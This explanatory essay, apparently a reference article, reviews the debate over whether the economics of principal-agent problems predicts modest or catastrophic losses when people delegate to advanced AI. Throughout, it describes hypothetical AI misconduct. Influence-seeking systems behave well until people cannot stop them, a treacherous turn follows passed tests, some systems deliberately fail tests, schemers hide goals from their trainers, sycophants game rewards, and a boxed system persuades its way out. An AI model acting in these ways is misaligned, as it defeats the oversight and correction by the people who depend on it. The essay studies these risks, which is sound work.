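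Hanson also argued in 2019 that even if agency problems with AI turned out to be unusually severe, that would not justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knew the details, just as it would have been far too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future focus on AI risk.

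A comment under Hanson's post describes an early experiment by Phelps and Ranson, *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), in which agents built on two of OpenAI's language models did a simple online shopping task. Both overrode their principal's objectives. The older model, GPT-3.5, adjusted its behaviour more to changes in who knew what, while the newer GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the dispositions it had from training. Two models and one task are too few to show whether smarter agents are worse. But developers can now run such tests on the agents they sell, so the objection that it is too early to study the problem is much weaker for present systems. It still applies somewhat to far more advanced agents, whose details remain unknown.

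## The case that ordinary agency losses could still cost humans their influence

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a two-part scenario that Hanson read as a prediction of enormous agency losses. Carlier and Davidson later asked Christiano whether it implied extremely high rents, and he said it didn't. He expects rents of about the usual size, and thinks humans could lose control of their future anyway.

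### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. Society would then get much better at raising reported life satisfaction, for instance, without improving as much at helping people live good lives.

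At first the proxies work fairly well, and companies that pursue profit mostly deliver what customers want. Eventually, in Christiano's account, the most effective ways to raise profit are manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice such gaming and improve the proxies, but the fixes become too complicated for humans to reason about, so people leave those to trial and error too. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because, as Christiano writes, "People really will be getting richer for a while." A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

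The second part concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that understands its situation and seeks influence would score well too, because scoring well gets it deployed and trusted. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is very specific. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be a good strategy. He finds it very plausible that such systems would appear by default.

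Testing may not remove systems that seek influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano thinks people can suppress these systems only while people have some advantage in knowledge over them. Early on, the systems make themselves useful. Later, a war or a serious cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail together, when people can no longer recover without them. The systems would then have less reason to keep behaving well. People could also lose control quietly, for example when military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

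### Why agency rent does not register the loss

The worked example shows how ordinary rents could lead to such an outcome. In it, the principal keeps 60 from each project and the agent earns a rent of 10. Suppose they do one project a year, the principal spends 55 and saves 5, and the agent saves its whole rent. After 30 years, ignoring interest, she has saved 150 and the agent 300, so the agent holds two thirds of their combined savings. This happens even though the rent never rose above 10 a year and she was right to delegate every time.

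Adding up the rents gives the correct total, 300, but doesn't show what the agent will do with the money. In Carlier and Davidson's example, an employee uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots her employer. The employer's loss is much larger than the rent, but the shooting is not part of the job, and models of agency usually end when the job is done and paid for. A broader measure of agency cost would include the shooting, because it would compare the principal's whole life with the one she would have had with a perfectly faithful agent, but economists seldom calculate anything so broad.

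Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems could become rich only through rents, since the rest of the wealth they produce would go to their owners. If competition or inspection kept those rents close to zero, AI systems would gain little influence this way. They would also need to be able to keep what they gain from one task to the next.

Christiano's clarification only partly fits the original scenario. Hanson told him that machines manipulating the people they appear to help is an agency failure, not just a shift in relative wealth. Carlier and Davidson also thought Hanson's reading was reasonable given how the post was worded. A customer whose supplier has turned to extortion is harmed within the relationship, whatever the supplier later does with the money. Christiano's answer is most convincing for the gradual accumulation of influence, and less convincing for the corrupted companies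 and police forces in the first part.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano accepted the comparison between a misaligned AI system and a bad employee, but asked listeners to imagine ten bad employees for every human. He said people might not be able to take the work back, because they may have nobody else who can do it nearly as efficiently, and because by the time they learn things are going badly, the systems may control the machinery people would have used to replace them. He compared humans in this position to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but never sees anything happen and can't find out whom to hold accountable. This person has lost influence without losing any recorded wealth, so comparing bank balances would not reveal the loss.

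### A game between two monarchs

Christiano replied to the monarch example that if a neighboring ruler had smarter advisers, the child monarch would have to defer more to its own. Hanson asked for a model in which both rulers end up worse off. The following game is such a model, with payoffs invented only for illustration.

Each kingdom is worth 6 to its ruler as long as the ruler makes the important decisions. A ruler who defers to the advisers loses 2, because the advisers run part of the kingdom for their own purposes. If only one ruler defers, that ruler's kingdom can outmanoeuvre the other and take 4 from it. The child's payoff comes first in each cell.

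| | Neighbour keeps control | Neighbour defers |
|---|---|---|
| Child keeps control | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Child defers | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the neighbour keeps control, the child gets 8 by deferring and 6 by keeping control. If the neighbour defers, the child gets 4 by deferring and 2 by keeping control. The child therefore defers in either case, as does the neighbour, and both get 4. If the advisers were duller and could take only 1 from a neighbour who keeps control, deferring would bring the child 5 instead of 6 when the neighbour keeps control, and 4 instead of 5 when the neighbour defers. Both rulers would then keep control and get 6, which is more than they get with the smarter advisers.

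The game is the model Hanson asked for, but its result depends on how loyal the advisers are and how much wealth they add. If they are perfectly loyal, both rulers lose nothing by deferring and stay at 6. If smart advisers also make each kingdom richer by 3, both rulers defer and end up with 7, more than they started with. Better agents make both rulers worse off only when the extra wealth is smaller than what the rulers lose by giving up control. The rulers could also agree to keep control, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to check on each other.

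### Retirement in a rich country

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson had described a future in which humans do well without being in charge. He asks the reader to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. Most people would want useful goods at low prices, some people they know and like, and protection from theft and violence. Few would choose a country by how its inhabitants answer survey questions about values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, the best ones would be able and law-abiding, because such robots would make good trading partners.

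Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell. Like people choosing where to retire, they will need those around them to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable if not central place in such a rich world.

A commenter on the essay objected that markets have been fair only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so the shared law would need to prevent the concentration of power effectively. The commenter thought this might work with many competing AI systems, but not with one system in control. In his exchange with Hanson, Christiano doubted that property rights are very secure, especially in space, where he expects most of the future's resources to be. Hanson replied that nobody has defined rights in space because almost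 nobody can use them yet, and that people will define and protect them once they become valuable. That has often happened with new resources on Earth, though the most powerful parties usually had the most say in who got what.

Hanson and Christiano also seem to want different things. A participant in their discussion suggested that Hanson mainly cares about the difference between a comfortable retirement and a breakdown of property rights, while Christiano mainly cares about the difference between a comfortable retirement and a future shaped by human values. Better evidence could in principle settle whether property rights will hold, but two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a comfortable retirement is good enough, because that depends on their values.

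Suppose humans own all of an economy worth 100 today and one percent of an economy worth 1,000,000 later. Compared with the present, their wealth has grown a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. Christiano instead compares the future with what humanity could have achieved, and told Filan that the failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. On that measure, people could live better than anyone alive today and still have lost nearly all of what they could have had.

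Even someone indifferent to power has some reason to worry about humans' shrinking share of influence, because some goods are in fixed supply. If AI systems hold 99 percent of the money and bid for land as eagerly as people do, humans can afford only about one percent of it, however cheap everything else becomes. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their fraction of influence, but suggested that it probably affects how much they have in absolute terms for this reason.

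### The record so far

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel raised with Carlier and Davidson an objection to the first part of the scenario. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have relied on more measurable proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has generally improved. If pursuing such proxies intensely were enough to ruin a society, some of the damage should have shown up by now.

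He also questioned what it means for humanity to lose control of its future, in an Effective Altruism Forum post under the name bgarfinkel. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that it would bring slavery, disease and complex states. He argues that as long as people compete strongly, no generation really gets to choose its future. He suggested that the worry might instead be that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives, that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to coordinate. All of these could happen with AI systems that do roughly what their users intend. He compared the missed chance to the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, a failure that had much more to do with politics than with engineering. One commenter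 replied that AI may be humanity's first and last chance to take control, which would make the loss permanent even if humans never had control before.

The history of proxies is evidence against a rapid decline. But throughout that history, people harmed by a bad proxy could strike, vote, take their money elsewhere or refuse orders, and the institutions using the proxy needed them. That history is a good guide to the future only if people keep this leverage.

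### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans may not keep their influence. They hold that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence restrains them even when nobody intends it to. Companies, for example, make what people want largely because people earn the money to pay for it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent.

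If AI systems did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers. Governments could also come to need people less as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble them, and if AI systems also staffed its police and army, there would be no human soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

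Kulveit and colleagues' argument differs from Christiano's in that they think this drift could happen even if every AI system correctly follows its instructions. Every developer might then have a faithful agent and pay it no agency rent. But there would still be an agency problem between citizens, as principals, and the state, as their agent. Citizens have some enforcement power over a state that can't function without them. Loyal AI systems could weaken that power because they obey whoever runs the state.

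Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because companies no longer find it profitable to maintain the supply chains people depend on. The retirement Hanson imagines for humans resembles the relative case, and his argument holds only if it never becomes the absolute one.

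Competition again makes this loss of influence hard to stop. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. Remedies in one area can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people's spending power but leaves them reliant on a state that has less need of them.

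One reader objected that bureaucracies and corporations were already disempowering people long before AI. The reply was that those organisations still need humans to run them, which gives people some bargaining power that AI could remove. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect, so fear of losing their place could produce political movements and conflict long before machines replace them. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In the game above, a ruler who resisted alone fell from 4 to 2, so resistance would have to include the main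 competitors to change the outcome. Jedlička's argument makes such resistance more plausible but doesn't show that it would succeed.

### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes present a formal model in which small, ordinary imperfections lead to a total loss. Firms in the model use machines to produce output, which can become either new machines or goods for people. Software in each machine sets the split. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into goods. New machines inherit this software, occasionally with a small error.

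Suppose an error causes a machine to make 1.01 new machines instead of one. If nothing held them back, its descendants would outnumber those of an efficient machine by almost three to one after 100 rounds, and by about 21,000 to one after 1,000. The market can prevent this when buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. The price of the faulty machines then falls, firms use them less in production, and they disappear.

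Ely and Szentes then let buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance. A machine that diverts slightly too much output reproduces slightly more, but looks almost the same as an efficient one. As the diversion gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a machine that diverts an extra fraction *d* of its output gains an advantage of *d* and faces a market penalty of 100*d*². A machine that diverts an extra 10 percent gains 0.1 and loses 1, so it dies out. One that diverts an extra 0.1 percent gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0001, so it spreads. Better monitoring could raise the 100 to 10,000, but a small enough diversion would still spread.

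Ely and Szentes prove that if monitoring is even slightly imperfect, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines produce only machines and people consume nothing. This conflicts with Hanson's default assumption that losses grow in proportion to value. The first faulty machine causes its owner almost no loss, but people eventually lose all their consumption. The result doesn't require machines to be smarter than anyone or to seek influence.

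The result depends on assumptions that the real world may not satisfy. The model has no government, and its consumers only buy goods, whereas real people would presumably notice an economy producing less and less for them and try to intervene. Engineers can also copy an approved program exactly and use it to replace faulty versions, which animal breeders can't do. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object on related grounds to the argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so the fact that AI systems change and spread does not by itself show that they will evolve as wild animals did. The danger Ely and Szentes describe is greatest where machines design their own successors and people check only the results.

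## The case that a much smarter agent is a different problem

Unlike the machines in Ely and Szentes's model, which ruin people without being clever, the agent in the scenario that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made well known does harm because it is clever. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) accepted that developing a far more capable AI system is a principal-agent problem, but he thought it contained two such problems, only one of which was familiar.

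### Bostrom's two agency problems

The familiar problem is between the sponsor of an AI project and the people who build the system. A government or an investor may worry that a programmer will sabotage the project or steer it towards his own ends. Organizations routinely manage this kind of conflict with background checks, software that records who changed what, and independent auditors. These precautions cost money and slow the work down, so a project that believes it is in a close race may skimp on them, and Bostrom allows that the result could be catastrophic.

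The unfamiliar problem is between the project and the system it builds. The agent is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in practically every kind of thinking, and Bostrom says controlling it will take new techniques. His main reason is that a trial period would no longer reliably show whether the agent is safe. If a developer kept the system in a closed environment and released it only if it behaved well, a system with unfriendly goals would also behave well, provided it was clever enough to see that this would get it released. It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose, to avoid alarming people with its ability.

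The more often an unfaithful system would pass a test, the less a pass should reassure the developer. Suppose she thinks the system is as likely to be faithful as not, and that a faithful one always passes. A pass raises her confidence from 50 percent to about 91 percent if an unfaithful system passes 10 percent of the time, but only to about 51 percent if it passes 95 percent of the time. Repeating the test helps with a clumsy system, which will eventually fail, but it helps much less with a system that has worked out what the test is for, since the same reasoning lets it pass every time.

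Human employees also behave better on probation, and employers hire them anyway, because an employer can still dismiss or sue someone who changes afterwards. Bostrom imagines a system that changes only when it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters, which he calls the treacherous turn. The system doesn't have to plan this far in advance. If its goal were to make its sponsor happy, it might give good advice and earn money for years, until it became intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

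Bostrom uses a story to answer the objection that AI abilities will grow gradually and give people time to learn. In the story, abilities do grow gradually, but people learn the wrong lesson. Driverless vehicles crash less as they get smarter, and military robots kill fewer bystanders, so everyone concludes, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. This is true of systems whose failures are mistakes, but not of a system that can behave well until it has a chance to act against people.

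The story leaves out systems that try to deceive people and do it badly. If abilities grow gradually, such systems may well appear before any that deceive competently, and developers could learn a great deal from catching them. Bostrom recommends planting temptations, such as a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown if the system tries to use it. He also warns that impatient developers may switch the system back on. Gradual progress therefore weakens his argument to the extent that systems try to deceive people before they can do it well, and that developers take the early cases seriously.

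Bostrom also considered something close to a wage. In a passage that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes in a summary of the book, he imagines a system that wants only certain secret strings of numbers, which its principal hands over one at a time. The first string gives the system 99 percent of the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Betrayal carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, while cooperation carries a risk of less than 1 percent.

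Suppose losing one token also ends the supply. A system that betrays its principal then has at most a 98 percent chance of getting anything, so it can expect at most 0.98 of its maximum. A system that cooperates can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone, so it cooperates, though the margin is small. This is an ordinary incentive contract, and if its assumptions hold, it works however clever the agent is. Bostrom questions these assumptions. The system might distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear that someone else will replace them, and take dangerous precautions. The principal might also be unable to tell whether the system's work was good for her, in which case she would be rewarding the wrong thing.

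### The eight-year-old heir

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates the difficulty of testing with a story in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She asks the reader to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a company worth $1 trillion, with no trusted adult to turn to. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. With no CVs or references, the child has to rely on whatever interviews and trials they can think up.

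Many people apply, including saints who sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests, sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of an instruction, and schemers who want control of the company for their own purposes. If the child asks them all to explain their plans, the plan that sounds best to an eight-year-old may be terrible. If the child prefers whoever makes the decisions an eight-year-old would make, the company will probably fail. Letting several candidates run the company for a trial period doesn't help much, because a sycophant or a schemer can also keep the child happy and the bank balance high until the trial ends. The money may be gone before the child is old enough to see the mistake.

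The child stands for people who train AI systems by deep learning, which adjusts the connections in a large network until it scores well. Training selects for behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Cotra illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise an invented object from examples that all happen to be red. The network may learn the colour when its trainers meant the shape, and its answers will be right until it is shown a blue version of the object.

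With more capable systems the same ambiguity could extend to goals. A sycophant that gives financial advice and is rewarded for high returns might learn to put customers into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent. Cotra's schemer designs drugs. Early in training, understanding physics and chemistry nearly always helps it, so it acquires a drive to understand them. Later it knows enough to realise that it is a model in training and that its trainers would remove this drive if they noticed it. From then on it designs drugs exactly as its trainers want, until they can no longer control it.

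Hanson's young monarch is in nearly the same position as this heir, yet Hanson drew a hopeful conclusion. This is partly because he asks whether a child does worse as the candidates become more capable, while Cotra asks whether the child can tell which candidates are loyal. The conclusion also depends on what protects the child after a bad choice, and Cotra assumes from the start that the child has none of the courtiers, soldiers and laws that ordinarily protect a young monarch.

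Whether a more able agent is better for the child depends on what limits a disloyal agent's theft. Suppose the child chooses at random from candidates of ability *c*, a share *p* of whom are loyal, and a loyal agent adds *c* to the fortune. If courts and guardians hold a disloyal agent's theft to a fixed amount *k*, the child's expected gain is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*k*, which rises with ability as long as any candidate is loyal, as Hanson would predict. If only the agent's own ability limits the theft, so that a disloyal agent takes *c*, the expected gain is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = (2*p* − 1)*c*. Every increase in ability then raises the expected gain if 70 percent of candidates are loyal, but lowers it if only 30 percent are.

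The disputes Cotra lists between optimists and pessimists fit these quantities fairly well. Optimists tend to expect that training will readily produce saints, which means a high *p*, while pessimists think it will produce schemers more easily. Optimists also hope to reward some systems for reporting on others, which would keep theft down to something like *k*. Pessimists answer that schemers don't care about human approval and would do better by cooperating with one another. Some optimists reject the whole picture because they doubt that trained systems will have long-term goals. Optimists also expect plenty of practice on milder versions of the problem, while pessimists expect very little practice against deliberate deception.

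### Actions nobody thought to forbid

Another argument for a difference in kind concerns unawareness, in which the principal never thinks of the harmful action. The heir, by contrast, knows that an employee might steal.

Carlier and Davidson quote the standard example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. People ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that sets off a rapid reaction between the ocean and the atmosphere. The water recovers, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and everyone slowly suffocates. The machine is neither deceptive nor malicious. If it had asked to use up the oxygen, anyone would have refused, but nobody had thought of the possibility.

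Carlier and Davidson note that agency models typically show modest rents but leave out catastrophic actions that the principal is unaware of. The modest rents are therefore not evidence about how much harm such actions would do. Carlier and Davidson also doubt that we would learn much from models that include unawareness. Following a suggestion by the economist Daniel Garrett, they suspect that the assumptions of such a model would determine its outcome almost directly.

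A commenter, apparently Hanson, objected that people in real agency relationships are often unaware of what their agents could do. If this unawareness caused a large share of real losses, the commenter argued, economists would have had strong reason to model it. Anyone who expects disaster must therefore believe that unawareness of an AI system's options will be very different in type or scale from unawareness of a human agent's. Carlier and Davidson agreed about the scale and counted this against the disaster scenario, but added that the difference follows fairly naturally if a massive gap in intelligence opens suddenly.

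The speed of the change therefore matters. If the capability gap, the difference in ability between an agent and its supervisor, widens slowly, people should meet small surprises before large ones. For example, they might see a catalyst strip the oxygen from a test tank, and would then check every later proposal for its effect on the air. Small accidents teach less about dangers that appear only at full scale, or about new kinds of danger.

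Carlier and Davidson quote Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, as saying that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". A term that penalised any fall in atmospheric oxygen would have stopped Russell's machine, but only if somebody had thought to include it. In a later version of the example, which *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* recounts from Russell's BBC lectures, the people at a future climate conference have already allowed for the known pitfalls of narrow objectives, and the machine still finds the reaction that uses up the oxygen. Russell also points out that balancing speed, safety and legality is hard even in a task as narrow as driving.

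Bostrom makes the same point with an example in which programmers keep revising a system's goal. A system told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. Its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Each revision excludes only the methods the programmers have thought of. The example is dated in one respect, since current language models generally understand that people who ask for smiles don't want their faces paralysed. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand this too, but he claimed it would still pursue the goal it actually had, and would use its knowledge of what people meant mainly to avoid alarming them.

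LeCun's proposal is more promising if the added term is general. Developers could penalise all large side effects without listing them. Bostrom regards something like this as more feasible than writing down everything people value, but he warns that the system's measure of a large effect would have to match ours. A bad measure could forbid harmless things and permit terrible ones. LeCun may be right that a short term could provide most of the protection, but his description of it as "simple" is doubtful until someone has found the term and shown that it works on a system much smarter than the people who wrote it.

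### When delegating is worse than refusing

As a commenter under Hanson's post observed, a rational principal in the standard models never does worse on average by delegating than by refusing, though she may be unlucky in a particular case. Because she can always refuse, this holds however clever the agent is.

The commenter, almost certainly the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (a later reply in the thread calls him Rohin), thought it at least conceivable that an AI system could leave real people below this floor. The option to refuse protects a principal only if she knows when to use it, and a principal who misjudges the agent accepts offers she should have refused.

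Misjudging an agent is common and usually survivable. Someone who hires a bad decorator may end up with a worse room than before, but her loss is limited because the decorator can't do much to the rest of her life. Shah's argument becomes alarming only when a badly misjudged agent can also affect things far beyond the job, as Russell's machine can.

A principal who knows that she might be wrong can therefore partly restore the limit on how bad the outcome can be by restricting what the agent can affect. Bostrom discusses several ways to do this, down to a sealed system that may answer only yes or no. Tighter restrictions make the agent less useful. And as long as somebody reads the answers, the system has some influence on a person who might let it out, and it may be far better at persuading than that person is at resisting.

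A perfectly rational principal won't delegate if she expects to end up worse off, but she may still delegate at other people's expense. Carlier and Davidson describe a country at war that uses an AI system although it knows the system may do something catastrophic. If the alternative is defeat, the gamble can be worth taking for that country and still make humanity as a whole worse off. They suggest that this belongs less to the theory of agency than to the study of externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on outsiders. Better judgment by the principal would therefore not prevent every bad outcome of delegation.

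### Institutions stronger than the agent

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gave a different explanation of why economists find modest losses. According to Carlier and Davidson, he argued that economists usually assume someone enforces the contract, but institutions may not be able to enforce it against advanced AI. Embezzlers usually go no further than embezzlement because the police are stronger than they are, and economists mostly study agents in that position. On Armstrong's view, Hanson's reassurance depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI agents, and whether they could do so needs separate investigation.

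Ben Garfinkel suggested a reply, which Carlier and Davidson adopted. If people can't hold AI systems to their terms, they will promptly notice and stop using the systems. So wherever people still use AI agents, we should expect the terms to be enforceable. Similarly, in ordinary business, a supplier who breaks contracts with impunity soon has no customers.

A reader of their review found the reply plausible but far from certain. The reader granted that trial and error gives some reason to expect enforceable terms, but thought the reply assumed part of what was in dispute. For it to work, people have to notice the problem and be able to stop using the agents. They will have nothing to notice if a system keeps to its terms until it no longer needs to. A firm whose rivals all use AI agents may be unable to give them up, and an agent that is stronger than the courts may not accept dismissal.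 Garfinkel's reply works well against agents that cheat early and often, but those are the agents that worry Bostrom least.

Another reader thought Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally. The reader argued that people will mostly delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motives, and that a system has every reason to preserve its motives, so the contract is self-enforcing. Carlier and Davidson replied that a system's motives and enforcement of the contract are separate parts of an agency model, and that both are relevant. If developers could give a system exactly the motives they wanted, enforcement would hardly matter, but the less control they have over its motives, the more they need someone able to stop it.

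Bostrom had raised much the same concern as Armstrong. He compares a superintelligence to a charitable foundation that has become more powerful than the billionaire who set it up. Whatever its directors want, the foundation obeys the law, because the state could otherwise fine it or close it. But legal and economic penalties can't restrain an agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If several AI systems balance one another, penalties may still work, but they prevent only the worst outcomes. In Bostrom's example, if the billionaire let a random word generator choose the foundation's mission, the law would keep the foundation from hurting anyone but not from wasting her money.

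### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now defend the most extreme version of this position. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect a superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's to kill every human being.

Part of their case is that developers don't understand what they are making. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an earlier essay apparently by Soares, contrasts early AI researchers, who tried to develop a theory of how minds work, with modern engineers, who train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Someone who hires a stranger can guess what he is likely to want because they are both human. If Soares is right, developers can't make even that kind of guess about the systems they train.

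There would also be no second attempt after a failure that ends humanity's prospects, as Bostrom observes. Ordinary agency problems become manageable largely because employers learn from the people who cheated them. Russell shares this worry. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he compares relying on such a system to boarding an aeroplane that must never fail, "having never been tried or tested before". But he is working on systems that would be happy for people to switch them off, so he evidently thinks a safe design is possible.

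Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on several claims: that the system wants something incompatible with human survival, that its developers fail to detect this in time, and that nobody is strong enough to stop it afterwards. Someone could agree that a hostile superintelligence would be unstoppable but doubt that training would produce one. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that making advanced AI safe is much harder than most language model researchers believe, but not as hopeless as Yudkowsky seems to think. It also treats learning from text as safer than reinforcement learning, and warns that many reasons for feeling comfortable about current models are getting weaker. The blog that published Cotra's essay later ran *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, which repeats her analogy and calls the risk serious, but rejects the conclusion that humanity is doomed if nobody has solved the problem by the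 time very powerful AI arrives.

In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI. This would be sensible advice if the disasters were very improbable, but Bostrom, Cotra's pessimists and Yudkowsky all deny that they are. Agar's conclusion therefore depends on showing that they are wrong about the probability.

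There is also a dispute about whether any of this is a new kind of problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that existing economics already covers its main case, scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. According to the paper, AI researchers have coined terms such as "deferred subversion", which resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, for ideas that economists had already defined in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for participants who have private information and their own interests. Bostrom also calls the control problem a principal-agent problem, but he and the paper disagree about remedies. A mechanism designer ordinarily assumes that the participants can't rewrite the rules and that she knows what they are able to do. Bostrom expects both assumptions to fail for a superintelligence.

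## What the economics of agency covers and what it leaves out

Carlier and Davidson take a position between Hanson's and Bostrom's. They think the principal-agent framework fits AI systems well enough, but that most of economists' findings from it don't apply to the scenarios people fear. If they are right, those findings are weak evidence either way about whether advanced AI will be manageable.

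They searched the economic literature and spoke to several contract theorists, economists who study how parties with different interests and information can best make agreements. They also discussed the work with Hanson, Christiano and Garfinkel.

In this framework, an agent's rents depend on the task, what the agent knows that the principal doesn't, how accurately the principal can judge the work, and competition. More complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor and leave agents with larger rents, so rents should rise if smarter AI systems take on such tasks or become harder to watch. Stronger competition between systems that are easy to copy could push rents down. Carlier and Davidson found no research on which effect would be larger, although the answer affects Christiano's scenario, in which ordinary rents make AI systems rich.

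### What economists have assumed

Carlier and Davidson rank as most serious the difficulty that economists have rarely studied a principal who is less able than her agent. They found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more bounded than the agent's.

When economists model one party as having limited rationality, they usually choose the agent. Research on exploitative contracts, for example, studies the mistakes individuals make when dealing with a more capable firm. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that it is certainly possible to limit the principal instead, but that economists mostly haven't because of the questions they have chosen to ask. Carlier and Davidson also quote a review of behavioural contract theory, which found that the principal is fully rational in almost all applications. If Yamashita is right, the shortage of models with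 large losses from a capability gap reflects economists' interests and is weak evidence about the size of those losses.

The moderator who selected the review for LessWrong's curated posts praised it but complained that Carlier and Davidson mention "extensive searching" without describing how they searched, even though many of their conclusions depend on not having found papers. A systematic review would have listed the search steps so that others could repeat them and spot omissions. The criticism is fair, and the count of two papers is unreliable. But such models were very probably rare in 2020. Yamashita and the review of behavioural contract theory both support that finding, as does the failed search by the reader who tried to check Hanson's claim about limited principals.

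Small changes in assumptions can also change this field's results a great deal. Carlier and Davidson call the models brittle, and quote the textbook *Contract Theory* (not Carroll's work of the same name) on how few general results economists can prove about the best form of contract. In the original version of the project worth 100, for example, a shirking agent succeeds with probability 0.4 and the rent is 10. If that probability is 0.5, the principal must pay 33.3 for success to get honest work, and the rent rises to 16.7. If it is 0.55, she would have to pay 40, which would leave her 48 on average. She does better to pay nothing, let the agent shirk and keep an average of 55, so the rent drops to zero.

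The principal's loss changes little, though. Compared with perfect observation, she loses 16.7 in the first of these variations and 15 in the second. At least in this example, how rich agents will become is much harder to predict than how much their principals will lose.

In the great majority of models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take, which rules out accidents like the one with Russell's ocean machine. Carroll's model is an exception.

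The enforcement that Armstrong questioned is part of the textbook's standard case, a market economy in which a court perfectly enforces any lawful contract. Carlier and Davidson looked at two lines of research on arrangements that depend less on courts. In the first, both parties keep to a contract because they want to continue doing business with each other. They doubt that this helps, since an AI system that the police and army can't restrain would have little to gain from more business with humans. In the second, called optimal delegation, the principal pays no wage and instead restricts what the agent may do, much as a developer might confine an AI system. Economists who study this assume the restrictions hold and ask which ones are best, whereas people worried about AI want to know whether the restrictions would hold.

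Even strong courts can be of no use when they cannot verify what happened. LaCroix distinguishes hidden action and hidden information from non-verifiability, where both parties may see what happened but no third party can confirm it. For example, a client might know that an AI system's advice was careless but be unable to prove it to a judge.

### Would a model of unawareness help?

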